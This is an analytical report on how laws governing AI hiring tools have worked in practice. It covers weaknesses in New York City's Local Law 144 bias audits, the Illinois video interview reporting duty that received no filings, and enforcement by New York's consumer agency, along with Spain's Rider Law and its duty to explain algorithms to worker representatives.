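In the audit that Pfizer posted, DCI explains that it calculated ratios separately for each employer's use of the assessment and then averaged them. This required using the same comparison group at every employer. DCI chose the group with the highest selection rate among those with enough applicants across the employers, which was not always the group with the highest rate overall.

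The choice of comparison group can make other groups' results look better. For an assessment of agreeableness, DCI used Black women as the comparison group, which gave Asian women a ratio of 1.22 and Black men a ratio of 0.94. If Asian women were the comparison group instead, the ratio for Black men would be about 0.77 (0.94 divided by 1.22), below the four-fifths mark. This is an approximation, because the same groups may not have had enough applicants at every employer. But a reader who looked only for figures below 0.8 would not notice the gap between Black men and Asian women.

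### Pooled, repeated and invented data

The law lets employers rely on results from other companies that use the same tool. About 75% of the reports used real applicants' data, but readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report.

Employers use the same software differently. NYCLU, the ACLU's New York affiliate, gives the example of one employer that interviews anyone who scores above five and another that interviews only those who score nine or more. Two groups of applicants could pass the first cut-off at similar rates and the second at very different rates. An audit that pools the two employers' applicants may not accurately describe the results at either employer.

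Pooling data from several employers can create a disparity that none of them has. Suppose one employer advances 80% of its applicants and another advances 20%, each at the same rate for men and women. If 90 men and 10 women apply to the first, and 10 men and 90 women apply to the second, then in the combined data the tool advances 74 of 100 men and 26 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.35 for women.

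DCI's method avoids this error by calculating each employer's ratio before averaging, which would give 1.0 here. But an average can hide a real disparity. DCI averages on a logarithmic scale, so equally weighted ratios of 0.65 at one employer and 1.0 at another would average 0.81. An applicant to the first employer would see a figure above 0.8 and have no way to learn that that employer's ratio was 0.65.

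DCI Consulting made a similar point before Gerchick and colleagues published their study. In *NYC Local Law 144*, an article it wrote as the law approached its first anniversary, DCI warned that poor aggregation can hide disparities or produce false ones, and noted that the law sets no standard of expertise for auditors. DCI sells audits and was recommending people with its own staff's training, but the example above shows that the warning is sound. In its audit for Pfizer, DCI also noted that several of the city's requirements do not match accepted practice for measuring adverse impact, and that it followed them only to comply with the law.

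Pooling also explains why some employers published the same numbers. Gerchick and colleagues called these results "silent duplicates" because nothing in the reports alerted readers to them. For example, the drug company Pfizer and the clothing retailer Burlington posted identical results by sex for HireVue's adaptability assessment. An applicant comparing these results would learn nothing about how the two employers differed. The researchers could not establish the cause of every duplicate, and some may have been coincidences.

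The practice continued after their study ended. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers software from the vendor Eightfold that scores how well an applicant matches a job. The trading firm Jump Trading posts BABL AI's summary on its website, although the ratios in it describe applications to Eightfold's customers in general. DLA Piper has since advised employers not to assume that an audit from their vendor complies with the law.

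The least informative audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. The law allows this when there are too few real data, and 16% of the reports did it. In one case, the auditor gave invented applicants random scores. With a large enough sample, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, however biased the real tool is. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. For a further 9% of reports, the researchers could not tell whether the data were real.

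### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Applicants do not have to state their race or sex, and many do not. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked this information for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half of them. Auditors calculate the ratios without these applicants, but must report how many they left out.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing race data could matter. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and another 50 applicants did not state their race. If the comparison group's selection rate is 0.5, the published ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8, which excludes those 50 applicants.

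At one extreme, all 50 applicants of unknown race are Black and the tool rejected every one. It then selected 40 of 150 Black applicants, a rate of 0.27, and the ratio is 0.53. At the other extreme, all 50 are Black and the tool selected every one, so the rate is 90 of 150, or 0.6, and the ratio is 1.2. In general, if a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). Dividing both by the comparison group's rate gives the range for the ratio.

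The applicants who left the question blank probably don't all belong to one group, so the researchers also tried assuming that they had the same racial mix as the applicants who answered. In the example, if a fifth of those who answered were Black, the researchers would count 10 of the 50 who didn't answer as Black.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Black applicants' selection rate | Impact ratio |
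|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All are Black and the tool rejected them | 40 of 150 | 0.53 |
| All are Black and the tool selected them | 90 of 150 | 1.20 |
| 10 are Black and the tool rejected them | 40 of 110 | 0.73 |
| 10 are Black and the tool selected them | 50 of 110 | 0.91 |

Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% under the proportional one. Both figures include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published.

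Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools are biased. Even the proportional assumption allows for the possibility that the tool rejected every unknown applicant in a group, which is improbable. But the researchers' earlier work on demographic data found that people who withhold their race are unlikely to have the same racial mix as those who state it. The calculation also holds the comparison group's rate fixed, though some of the unknown applicants probably belong to that group, so the true range is wider in some cases.

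For the largest audits, the method produces ranges too wide to be useful. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) gives a ratio of 0.965 for Black applicants, based on 2.2 million applications, but the applicant's race was unknown in another 85.6 million. The true ratio could be from 0.02 to 1.47 under the extreme assumption, and from 0.15 to 1.41 under the proportional one.

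The vendor could narrow these ranges without asking anyone their race, by publishing how the tool scored the applicants whose race is unknown. Suppose the auditor reported that the tool had selected 20 of the 50 such applicants in the example. If the comparison rate again stays fixed, the ratio would be 0.62 in the worst case, where the 30 rejected applicants are Black and the 20 selected are not, and 1.00 in the best case, where the reverse is true. Without that information, the range was 0.53–1.20.

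Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report these results. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes a broader standard with nine items that every audit should disclose, none of which requires an organisation to collect more demographic data. It argues that auditors often already have a figure that would change how readers interpret the published one.

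Eightfold's results show why such a figure would be useful. Among applicants of known sex, about 61% scored at or above the median for all applicants. This could be because many people tied at the median, since the score moves in half-star steps, or because applicants who did not state their sex scored lower. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If the second is right, the audit leaves out a group that received lower scores.

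Another option is to estimate the missing information, which investigators sometimes do with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method combines a person's surname and address with census data to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), the US government and Meta agreed to use a version of it to check for discrimination in housing adverts. New York's rule bars auditors from making such estimates. A regulator or researcher with the names and addresses could try it, but errors in the estimates would carry over into the impact ratios.

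Missing data affect the ratios for the smallest groups most. Auditors often used the city's 2% exemption to leave out the ratios for Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants. When an audit did include them, a few applicants of unknown race could move the ratio to almost any value.

### What a good result means

Some companies described their audits as proof that their software was fair. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group, or the number whose race or sex was unknown, in the audit's public version.

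Eightfold announced that its software had "passed" its 2026 audit. The auditor, BABL AI, gives a verdict on each part of its reports, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. But BABL AI's criteria allow ratios below 0.8 if the company offers an explanation based on possible causes. A pass therefore means that the company tested and documented its software as the criteria require. In the 2025 summary, BABL AI states that it did not certify the software as "bias-free", and Eightfold repeats the caveat lower down on its page.

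According to the 2025 summary, Eightfold ran the tests, while BABL AI inspected documents, interviewed staff, watched some of the analysis and checked samples of the data. The division of work resembles a financial audit, in which a company prepares its accounts and an outsider examines them. The arrangement gives some protection against false figures but leaves the vendor in charge of assembling the data. BABL AI's criteria call for an analysis of the uncertainty in the ratios, but the published tables do not include one.

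BABL AI audits both Eightfold and pymetrics, a maker of hiring assessments, but the two companies interpret similar ratios differently. The lowest ratio in Eightfold's 2026 audit is 0.88, for Asian women, and Eightfold marks it with a tick. pymetrics tells applicants that a ratio between 0.8 and 0.9 is acceptable but "evidence of bias that should be monitored". By that standard, the ratios for six of the 14 combined groups in Eightfold's results, including Black and White men, would need monitoring.

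A high ratio is also weak evidence that the software judges people well. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), from the audit firm Eticas, acknowledges that the impact ratio is practical because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who was qualified. For the same reason, the ratio cannot detect a tool that selects equal shares of each group but picks the wrong people within them.

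Averages across jobs can also hide gaps between the sexes in particular types of job. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency in Spain. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, for an impact ratio of about 0.93. Yet the ratio between the sexes was 0.76 in shortlisting for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries. The study concludes that a New York-style audit would have missed these gaps. The comparison is inexact because the Barcelona figures cover the whole path from registration to hiring, while a New York audit covers one tool. But New York auditors may also combine different jobs, so their audits could miss similar gaps.

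### Comparing one year's audits with the next

Employers need a new audit every year to keep using a covered tool. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. An outsider cannot tell whether the 12 missing audits were violations. An audit from December 2023, for example, would not yet have been due for renewal when the search ended.

Almost all of the 13 pairs had the same auditor and the same type of data in both years. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse the previous year's data period, while others used newer data or mixed old and new. Few reports gave a version number, so a reader could not tell whether the vendor had changed the software between audits.

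Eightfold's two most recent audits show how misleading a simple comparison can be.

| | 2025 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | January 2023 to December 2024 | January 2024 to December 2025 |
| Applications with sex unknown | 53.2 million (71%) | 75.0 million (76%) |
| Applications with race unknown | 60.3 million (79%) | 85.6 million (85%) |
| Men's ratio, as published | 0.932 | 0.962 |
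| Men's ratio, recalculated from the scoring rates | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Black applicants' ratio | 0.989 | 0.965 |
| Asian applicants' ratio | 0.957 | 0.938 |
| Lowest ratio for any combination of sex and race | 0.907 | 0.880 |

The apparent improvement in the published ratio for men, from 0.932 to 0.962, comes from an error in the earlier report. The 2025 audit gives scoring rates of 59.9% for men and 62.4% for women, and dividing the men's rate by the women's gives 0.96.

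The ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell slightly, but this does not show the software became more biased. Different people applied, the share of applicants of unknown race grew, and Eightfold's customers may have changed. Both audits also include all of 2024, which makes any change between 2023 and 2025 harder to see.

The comparison across employers is weaker still, because the set of published audits changes from year to year. Suppose ten employers publish ratios in the first year, eight of 0.9 and two of 0.7. If the two with low ratios publish nothing the next year, the average rises from 0.86 to 0.9 even though no employer has changed its software. *Null Compliance* cannot show a trend either, since it covers a single autumn. To find out whether bias fell, researchers would need results from before and after the law took effect for the same tools at the same employers, based on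 the employers' actual cut-offs.

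## Filings, complaints and enforcement in Illinois and New York

Enforcement in Illinois and New York City depended on information that others had to volunteer. Illinois relied on employers to report the race of applicants whom AI had screened by video, and none did in the first three years. Complaints from applicants were the main source of information in New York City, which appears to have received two in two years.

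### Three empty years in Illinois

Richards (2023), writing as director of Illinois's Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity, told the governor and legislature that employers had reported no data for the year to November 2022, the first year the reporting duty covered. Richards (2024) said the same of the following year, and the department's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) shows the same result for the year after that.

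The legislature had asked for an analysis of racial bias, but each of the three documents it received contained only a short description of the duty and a sentence reporting that there were no data. None estimates how many employers the duty covers or mentions any attempt to find them. The documents are therefore no evidence that the software treated applicants equally. The commerce department issued its *2026 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2026) in June, but the catalogue description repeats the duty without indicating whether anyone had filed, so the absence of filings is certain only up to November 2024.

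The word "solely" is one likely cause, since an employer that also considers applicants' résumés has nothing to report. An employer whose next round is a live video call arguably has nothing to report either, because it has not picked anyone for an "in-person" interview. Many employers moved interviews online during the pandemic, shortly before the reporting duty began, so this second gap may matter as much as the first.

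Another reason employers may not file is that the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so. Filing also gives a state agency figures on how applicants of each race fared, so a cautious lawyer would see little reason to recommend it.

But the lack of a penalty does not easily explain why Illinois received no filings at all. Some companies in New York published audits they did not think the law required, and a few Illinois employers might have been expected to file out of caution or habit. Suppose that only 20 employers had considered themselves covered, and that each had a 5% chance of filing in any year. The chance of no filings in three years would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%. The real chance would be higher, because an employer that ignores the duty one year will probably ignore it the next, and because many employers take advice from the same few law firms. Even so, the lack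 of filings suggests that hardly any employers thought the duty applied to them, though it does not show whether they were right.

It is also possible that few employers were using software of this kind. Tools that sort applicants were still in use, since Pfizer, JetBlue and other national companies posted New York audits of assessments by HireVue, a vendor best known for video interviews. Those audits do not show whether the same companies recorded interviews for jobs in Illinois, or whether they let the software's ranking alone decide who advanced. The state could learn more by asking vendors which of their Illinois customers use automatic cut-offs, but the Act gives the commerce department no power to make them answer.

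Illinois has since added a broader law, which has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The older reporting duty has still given the legislature no information about the tools it was meant to monitor.

### Why HireVue stopped analysing faces

The change in practice most often linked to the Illinois law came when the vendor HireVue stopped using facial analysis. In 2019 its software scored applicants partly on their facial movements. The company left facial analysis out of new assessments from early 2020 and announced in January 2021 that it had dropped the feature. It continued to score what applicants said.

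The dates fit several explanations for HireVue's change to its new assessments. Illinois's governor signed the video interview law in August 2019, and it took effect in January 2020, shortly before the change. In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue for unfair and deceptive practices. The press was also reporting criticism from researchers who doubted that a person's face could show how well they would do a job.

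HireVue said it gave up facial analysis because its analysis of language had improved so much that facial data added little to its predictions. Kevin Parker, then its chief executive, acknowledged that public concern had also played a part. A company under criticism has an obvious motive to present a retreat as a scientific decision, but the two reasons could both be true, since a controversial feature is easier to give up when it contributes little.

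There is less reason to credit the Illinois law for HireVue's change to its product. The law allowed facial analysis if the employer explained it and the applicant agreed, and it applied only to jobs in Illinois, whereas HireVue changed its product for all its customers. The duty to report race data cannot have been the cause, since the legislature had not yet passed it. The notice requirement might have contributed, because some employers would have been embarrassed to tell applicants that software was judging their expressions, but this is a guess. The campaign group and the press had drawn national attention to the practice without relying on the required notices.

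It is also unclear whether applicants fared better. HireVue removed one possible source of unfairness when it dropped facial analysis, but software that scores speech can still disadvantage people whose accents it transcribes badly. Race data from before and after the change might have shown whether the gap between groups narrowed, but Illinois began asking for such data only after the change and received none.

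### Applicants who can sue

An older Illinois law gives applicants much more power to act for themselves. Under the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a private company must tell people in writing and get their written consent before it collects a scan of their face geometry. If it fails to do so, they can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs do not need to show any further harm.

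In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, job applicants alleged that HireVue had collected their facial geometry from video interviews without the consent that Illinois's biometric privacy law requires. In February 2024 a federal judge let the case go ahead. The ruling did not establish that the allegations were true, because at that stage a judge asks whether they would break the law if they were.

Such cases attract lawyers because the potential damages are large. A vendor that negligently scanned the faces of 10,000 applicants could owe $10 million, even counting each person only once. One applicant can sue on behalf of the whole group, even if the others don't know the software exists. The video interview law, by contrast, states no penalty for an employer that fails to notify the same 10,000 people, and it gives them no express right to sue.

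The biometric law may therefore have given HireVue another reason to abandon facial analysis. The applicants sued only after the company announced its decision, but the 2019 ruling had already made the risk clear.

A right to sue over face scans is a limited check on hiring software. In a case like *Deyerler*, the court can decide whether the company obtained consent without learning whether the software favoured one group. A vendor can also avoid the biometric law by no longer measuring faces or other biometric features, even if its scores remain biased. The lawsuits do show that Illinois applicants and their lawyers will sue a vendor of interview software when the law gives them a claim.

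### Two complaints in New York

In New York City, DCWP can impose penalties under Local Law 144, but it has mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 in audit 2024-N-6. The fullest account of the audit, Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, reports that the Comptroller's staff interviewed city officials, read DCWP's procedures, posed as members of the public with complaints, and checked DCWP's work on a set of published bias audits.

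Two commercial guides for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, report two complaints in those two years. Neither is a strong source, but better sources also describe the number as small. Cunningham and Witt describe it as "very few". Vilda Vera Mayuga, the head of DCWP, told the city council in June 2025 that the agency had not received a significant number (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

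Some complaints may never have reached DCWP. The Comptroller's staff phoned 311, the city's general helpline, to report problems with hiring software, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls did not get through to DCWP. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* gives the number of calls as 12, which would mean that nine failed. According to Timko and Schmidt, operators often sent callers to the wrong agency, and one told the caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

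Misrouted calls cannot explain most of the shortfall in complaints, and most applicants probably never tried to complain. If one real caller in four got through, the two recorded complaints would imply about eight attempts. Even if only one in twenty got through, there would have been about 40 attempts in two years, in a city where large employers receive thousands of applications. Some people may also have given up on complaining online, where the Comptroller found the instructions unclear.

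Job applicants had little reason to complain. An applicant who received no notice would not know that software had scored her. If she did find out, she would gain little by complaining, since a fine goes to New York City and does not reopen her application. She would also have to accuse a company she might want to work for.

Few people had heard of the law, either. Mayuga told the council that DCWP had held roundtables with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups, and had told community organisations and other city agencies about the new rules. The Comptroller nevertheless found that the agency had done minimal outreach. Both could be true if, as Cunningham and Witt suggest, DCWP did not sustain its early efforts. The roundtables were also aimed at organisations, while enforcement depended on individual job seekers recognising and reporting violations.

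With two complaints in two years, employers risked very little by not complying. If 200 employers in the city used covered tools, each had a 0.5% chance of a complaint in a given year. Even if every complaint had led to the maximum annual fine of $547,500, the expected cost to each employer would have been about $2,700 a year.

### What the city missed in 32 companies' audits

DCWP looked beyond complaints once, when it reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and how the companies posted the results.

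The 17 potential violations among the 32 companies may involve fewer than 17 companies, because one company can have several. The Comptroller called them potential because nobody had investigated them fully. Some may not be violations, depending on how disputed parts of the rule are read, such as how close an auditor may be to a client.

DCWP found faults at one of 32 companies, but independent evidence suggests that this count was too low. In most of the audits they collected, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires. An inspector checking each of the law's requirements would probably find faults at many more of the 32 companies.

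DLA Piper reports that DCWP staff made their decisions without using the agency's own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulting the Office of Technology and Innovation, the city's technology agency, which had agreed to help. Mayuga had told the council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the city had given it no new resources when it took on the law. Its lack of expertise makes its failure to ask for technical help harder to defend. Its lack of new resources is a better excuse for doing few reviews than for doing them badly, because checking whether a web page contains a required date takes no special knowledge.

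How DCWP chose the companies matters more than either count. It took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU that listed companies with published audits, so every company it reviewed had already done much of what the law requires. DCWP did not review employers that had posted nothing, whose compliance outsiders cannot judge. A company could have concluded that publishing no audit was the surest way to avoid scrutiny.

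People who write about the audit have their own interests. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carried out many of the published audits, so its reports may have been among those the Comptroller criticised. The law firms that warn of tougher enforcement also sell advice on preparing for it. Their accounts agree on the main findings, but their predictions deserve more caution.

### Powers the city had and did not use

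Wright and colleagues believed that DCWP lacked the power to investigate without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement, but that DCWP rarely used this power. The agency's review of the 32 companies supports the Comptroller's reading of the law, since no complaint had prompted the review.

If DCWP had no power to look for violations, the council would need to amend the law, but if it had the power and didn't use it, a new commissioner could start looking without any legislation. Reading websites is the easiest part of looking for violations. To find out whether a company with no audit should have one, DCWP would have to ask which software the company uses and how much weight its recruiters give the scores.

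The Comptroller's staff tried choosing which companies to ask by searching recent EEOC cases and FTC complaints for those that made or used hiring software and might fall under the city's law. This method would find only companies that had already attracted attention elsewhere, but it would reach some that had published nothing.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt describe its response to the main criticisms as follows.

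| The Comptroller's criticism | DCWP's response |
|---|---|
| Complaints went astray, and staff kept poor records of them | Agreed to clarify the instructions, train staff and track each complaint from start to finish |
| Reviews of published audits missed likely violations | Agreed to consult the city's technology office, interview people and examine the tools |
| Nobody routinely checked that employers renewed their audits each year | Agreed to monitor renewals |
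| DCWP had not asked why so few people complained | Declined to research the question |
| DCWP rarely looked for violations without a complaint | Declined to set up a process for doing so |
| The 32 companies' audits contained at least 17 potential violations | Declined to investigate them all, but might review some |

The agency's claim that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations is true, but it is weak evidence that violations were rare. The agency had received almost no complaints through a system that lost most test calls, and it had reviewed only companies that published audits. It then rejected the two proposals most likely to show whether violations were widespread. The changes it accepted should help applicants who complain and put more pressure on employers whose audits are out of date or badly done. They would have little effect on employers that have never published an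 audit.

### Enforcement in 2026

Zohran Mamdani became mayor of New York City in January 2026 and put Sam Levine in charge of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Levine had run consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a rapid series of cases in his first months. The city sued Motoclick, a food delivery platform, and its chief executive over couriers' pay. Other delivery platforms agreed to pay more than $5 million. One of them also agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 workers whom, according to the city, it had wrongly removed from its app.

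Some of the early cases also concerned job seekers. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution against an employment agency that had charged illegal placement fees. In February, according to its *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026), the department inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 businesses. Local Law 144 also applies to employment agencies, but this campaign was about fees and exploitation, and Gibson Dunn lists no case under that law.

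DCWP's resources have also grown. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mamdani has increased the agency's budget and staff and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division. That division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. To collect as much under Local Law 144, the city would have to fine about 240 employers the maximum for a full year of unaudited use. The lack of money and expertise that DCWP cited in 2025 is therefore a less convincing reason for inaction now, although the hiring law still has to compete with cases that recover money directly for workers.

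Levine has also addressed AI, but mainly in dealings between companies and their customers. In October DCWP proposed a rule on automated customer service. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the rule would require companies to disclose that they use such a system and let customers speak to a person instead. Job applicants have no equivalent right under Local Law 144.

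Some signs suggest that hiring tools could get more attention. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for regulating AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, of which Local Law 144 is one. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools, pricing software and chatbots before DCWP contacts them. This is a law firm's precaution and does not show that the agency has begun to investigate any employer's tools.

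No fine under Local Law 144 is publicly known. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found enforcement actions rare and poorly documented, and that DCWP had not checked whether companies fixed the problems. This implies DCWP took some action before mid-2025, perhaps by writing to employers, but neither Timko and Schmidt nor DLA Piper mentions a penalty. Cunningham and Witt still described enforcement as quiet in August 2026. DCWP may have settled a case without publicity, but an unpublicised fine would do little to deter other employers.

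Gibson Dunn reports that the delivery settlements require platforms to send DCWP monthly reports, so that it can spot violations quickly, without waiting for a courier to complain. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, employers post their audits on their own websites and file nothing with the city.

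## What Spain's duty to explain algorithms to worker representatives produced

Spain's Rider Law helped move thousands of food couriers from self-employment to employment contracts, but its duty to explain algorithms to worker representatives has had little visible effect. *An incomplete double movement* (Vieira, 2025) found that by January 2024 no union had asked Uber Eats for the information, and Just Eat had not set up the algorithm committee it had promised. The duty gained some force in July 2025, when Spain's National Court ruled against a customer service company that had not explained the software used for its employees' shifts and breaks.

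### Two changes in one law

The Rider Law presumes that delivery couriers are employees and requires employers to inform worker representatives about algorithms. Accounts of the law often blur these two parts, though the second applies in every industry. Both first appeared in a decree-law that Spain's official gazette (BOE) published in May 2021. A law published in the BOE replaced the decree-law that September.

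Changes in couriers' contracts are therefore evidence about the presumption of employment, and they don't show whether any works council learned how an app assigns orders. *Empowering Collective Bargaining in the Platform Economy with Data and Algorithms* (Rodríguez Fernández, Cruces Aguilera et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the number of delivery workers with employment contracts doubled from 5,464 in May 2021 to 10,980 in August 2022. It also cites the economists Dolado, Jánez and Wellschmied, who found that the law increased employment but left some couriers self-employed and lowered wages.

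The presumption of employment affects who can use the right to information, because self-employed couriers cannot elect a works council. Glovo, which had about 41% of the Spanish delivery market, kept relying on self-employed couriers for more than three years after the law took effect, so most of its couriers could not use the right during that time.

### How the platforms reacted

Deliveroo announced at the end of July 2021, two weeks before the law took effect, that it planned to leave Spain, and it closed its service there that November. It said becoming a leading platform there would take too much investment. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues link the departure to the law, and report that Stuart, another delivery platform, left in 2024 for the same reason. The law was probably not the only cause of Deliveroo's departure, since a company in a stronger position might have stayed and paid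 the extra labour costs.

Glovo stayed in Spain but continued to describe itself as an intermediary between shops, customers and independent couriers, even though the Supreme Court had ruled in September 2020 that its couriers were employees. The labour inspectorate reclassified 41,000 workers as employees, and Glovo's bill for fines and unpaid social security contributions reached about €205 million. Spain also amended its criminal code so that employers could be imprisoned if they kept imposing unlawful contracts after the authorities had told them to stop.

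In November 2024 Just Eat sued Glovo for €295 million, arguing that it had competed unfairly by not employing its couriers. On December 2 Glovo announced that it would hire them, a change that would affect about 15,000 people. Oscar Pierre, one of its founders, was due to testify the next day in a criminal case over workers' rights. It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most, but all of them concerned employment status and none came from the duty to explain algorithms.

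Uber Eats first complied by employing its couriers through subcontractors known as fleets. In March 2022 it wrote an open letter asking the labour minister to enforce the law against all platforms. At the end of that year it partly returned to self-employed couriers. Vieira reports that it did so because it regarded a major competitor's refusal to comply as unfair competition. Weak enforcement against the competitor had therefore reduced Uber Eats' compliance.

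### What couriers gained and what they did not

Vieira studied food delivery in Barcelona, Madrid and Valencia from July 2022 to January 2024. The study draws on interviews with 36 people: 21 couriers, seven union leaders, two labour inspectorate officials and six dispatchers, who supervise couriers from an operations room. Many of them gave a second interview towards the end. Vieira also spent 66 hours observing couriers where they waited for orders.

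All the couriers interviewed worked, or had recently worked, for Just Eat or Uber Eats, the two platforms that had accepted the presumption of employment. The study therefore shows how couriers fared at companies that had at least initially complied. Vieira found many of the participants through other participants, so the sample may not be typical even of those two workforces.

The couriers had open-ended contracts with a basic wage, set hours, paid leave and social protection. They agreed that this was more secure than self-employment, and a regular salary allowed some to get a mortgage. But the Rider Law was not responsible for all of these gains. A separate labour reform restricted temporary contracts, the government raised the minimum wage, and a 2023 rule limited outdoor work in extreme heat.

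Job security did not always bring a decent income. Just Eat offered contracts of 12 to 30 hours a week, which suited students. Couriers who depended on the job found it hard to take a second one because their shifts rotated. One courier said that anyone with poor performance figures would stay on a 16-hour contract and earn about €500 a month.

Conditions at Uber Eats worsened during the study. When the platform partly returned to using self-employed couriers, it ended its contracts with several fleets, which laid off their couriers. Some of the remaining fleets cut couriers' hours. The fleets also chose which existing industry agreement to follow, and some made couriers buy and maintain their own equipment and paid nothing extra for nights or weekends. Many couriers began to wonder whether they had been better off self-employed.

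### Rules that couriers could not see

Couriers hired as employees were still managed by software. Uber Eats expected them to average at least two deliveries an hour, hand over each order within seven minutes of reaching the customer's area, and reject no orders without a good reason. Those who fell short could receive a warning, called a "strike", which usually led to a pay deduction. Repeated strikes could lead to dismissal.

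Couriers had little control over some of these figures. A courier could not complete two deliveries an hour if the app assigned only one. The dispatchers told couriers that they did not know how the app chose who got an order, and several dispatchers confirmed this to Vieira.

Just Eat measured the total time for each delivery. Its dispatchers could replay 30 days of a courier's movements to see where delays occurred, and they pressed even fast couriers to improve. Vieira found no case in which Just Eat dismissed someone for accumulated strikes, but couriers believed that slow times kept them from getting extra hours and better contracts.

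Many of the couriers' complaints were about rules that their representatives have a legal right to know. The right-hand column below shows how Article 64.4(d), which contains the information duty, applies to four of the problems Vieira describes.

| What couriers reported | What a works council could ask |
|---|---|
| Uber Eats judged them on deliveries per hour, but they could not control how many orders they received | What determines which courier gets an order? |
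| Orders arrived in the last minutes of a shift, leading to as much as 40 minutes of unpaid work | Does the app take the end of a shift into account? |
| Just Eat couriers who slowed down in the rain ended up with worse figures | Does the system adjust delivery times for the weather? |
| Just Eat couriers suspected that dispatchers gave their favourites the best delivery areas | What rules assign the areas, and can staff override them? |

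The answers would not have settled every dispute. If Just Eat had said that its software assigned areas at random, for example, a courier could still have suspected a dispatcher of interfering. But the works council could have compared that explanation with a month of actual assignments, which no single courier could do.

Subcontracting made it harder for worker representatives at Uber Eats to get explanations of the algorithm. The duty to explain falls on the employer, which was the subcontracted fleet, but Uber Eats controlled the app. A fleet that did not know how the app assigned orders could not usefully explain it to its works council. Employers in New York had a similar problem when they needed records from the vendors whose software they leased.

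### Who asked for the information

None of the unions in Vieira's study had requested information about Uber Eats's algorithms. Union leaders said this was because they had more urgent problems, such as faulty payslips and work equipment, and did not feel ready for a technical discussion.

The labour inspectorate was no better prepared. An official interviewed in 2022 reported receiving no complaints about the duty, no instructions to enforce it and no training. In the last round of interviews, a second official said that nothing had changed and that inspectors could not check whether the information a company gave them was accurate. No lawsuit over algorithmic management at Just Eat or Uber Eats had reached the courts by January 2024.

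The inspectorate had shown with Glovo that it could pursue a large platform for years. But inspectors were used to handling employment status, and each reclassified worker brought in social security contributions. The maximum fine for failing to inform worker representatives is €7,500, so it would take more than 27,000 such fines to equal Glovo's €205 million bill.

Two officials cannot speak for the whole inspectorate, and Vieira's evidence covers only two platforms. But Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues, whose research continued until May 2025, describe a similar pattern. The complaints to the inspectorate that they list concern employment status, agency hiring and unreliable working-time records, and none concerns a refusal to explain an algorithm.

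Neither study counts the works councils across Spain that have asked for the information or the companies that have provided it. Neither describes an explanation that a platform gave a works council under Article 64.4(d). Companies in other industries may have provided explanations that researchers didn't notice.

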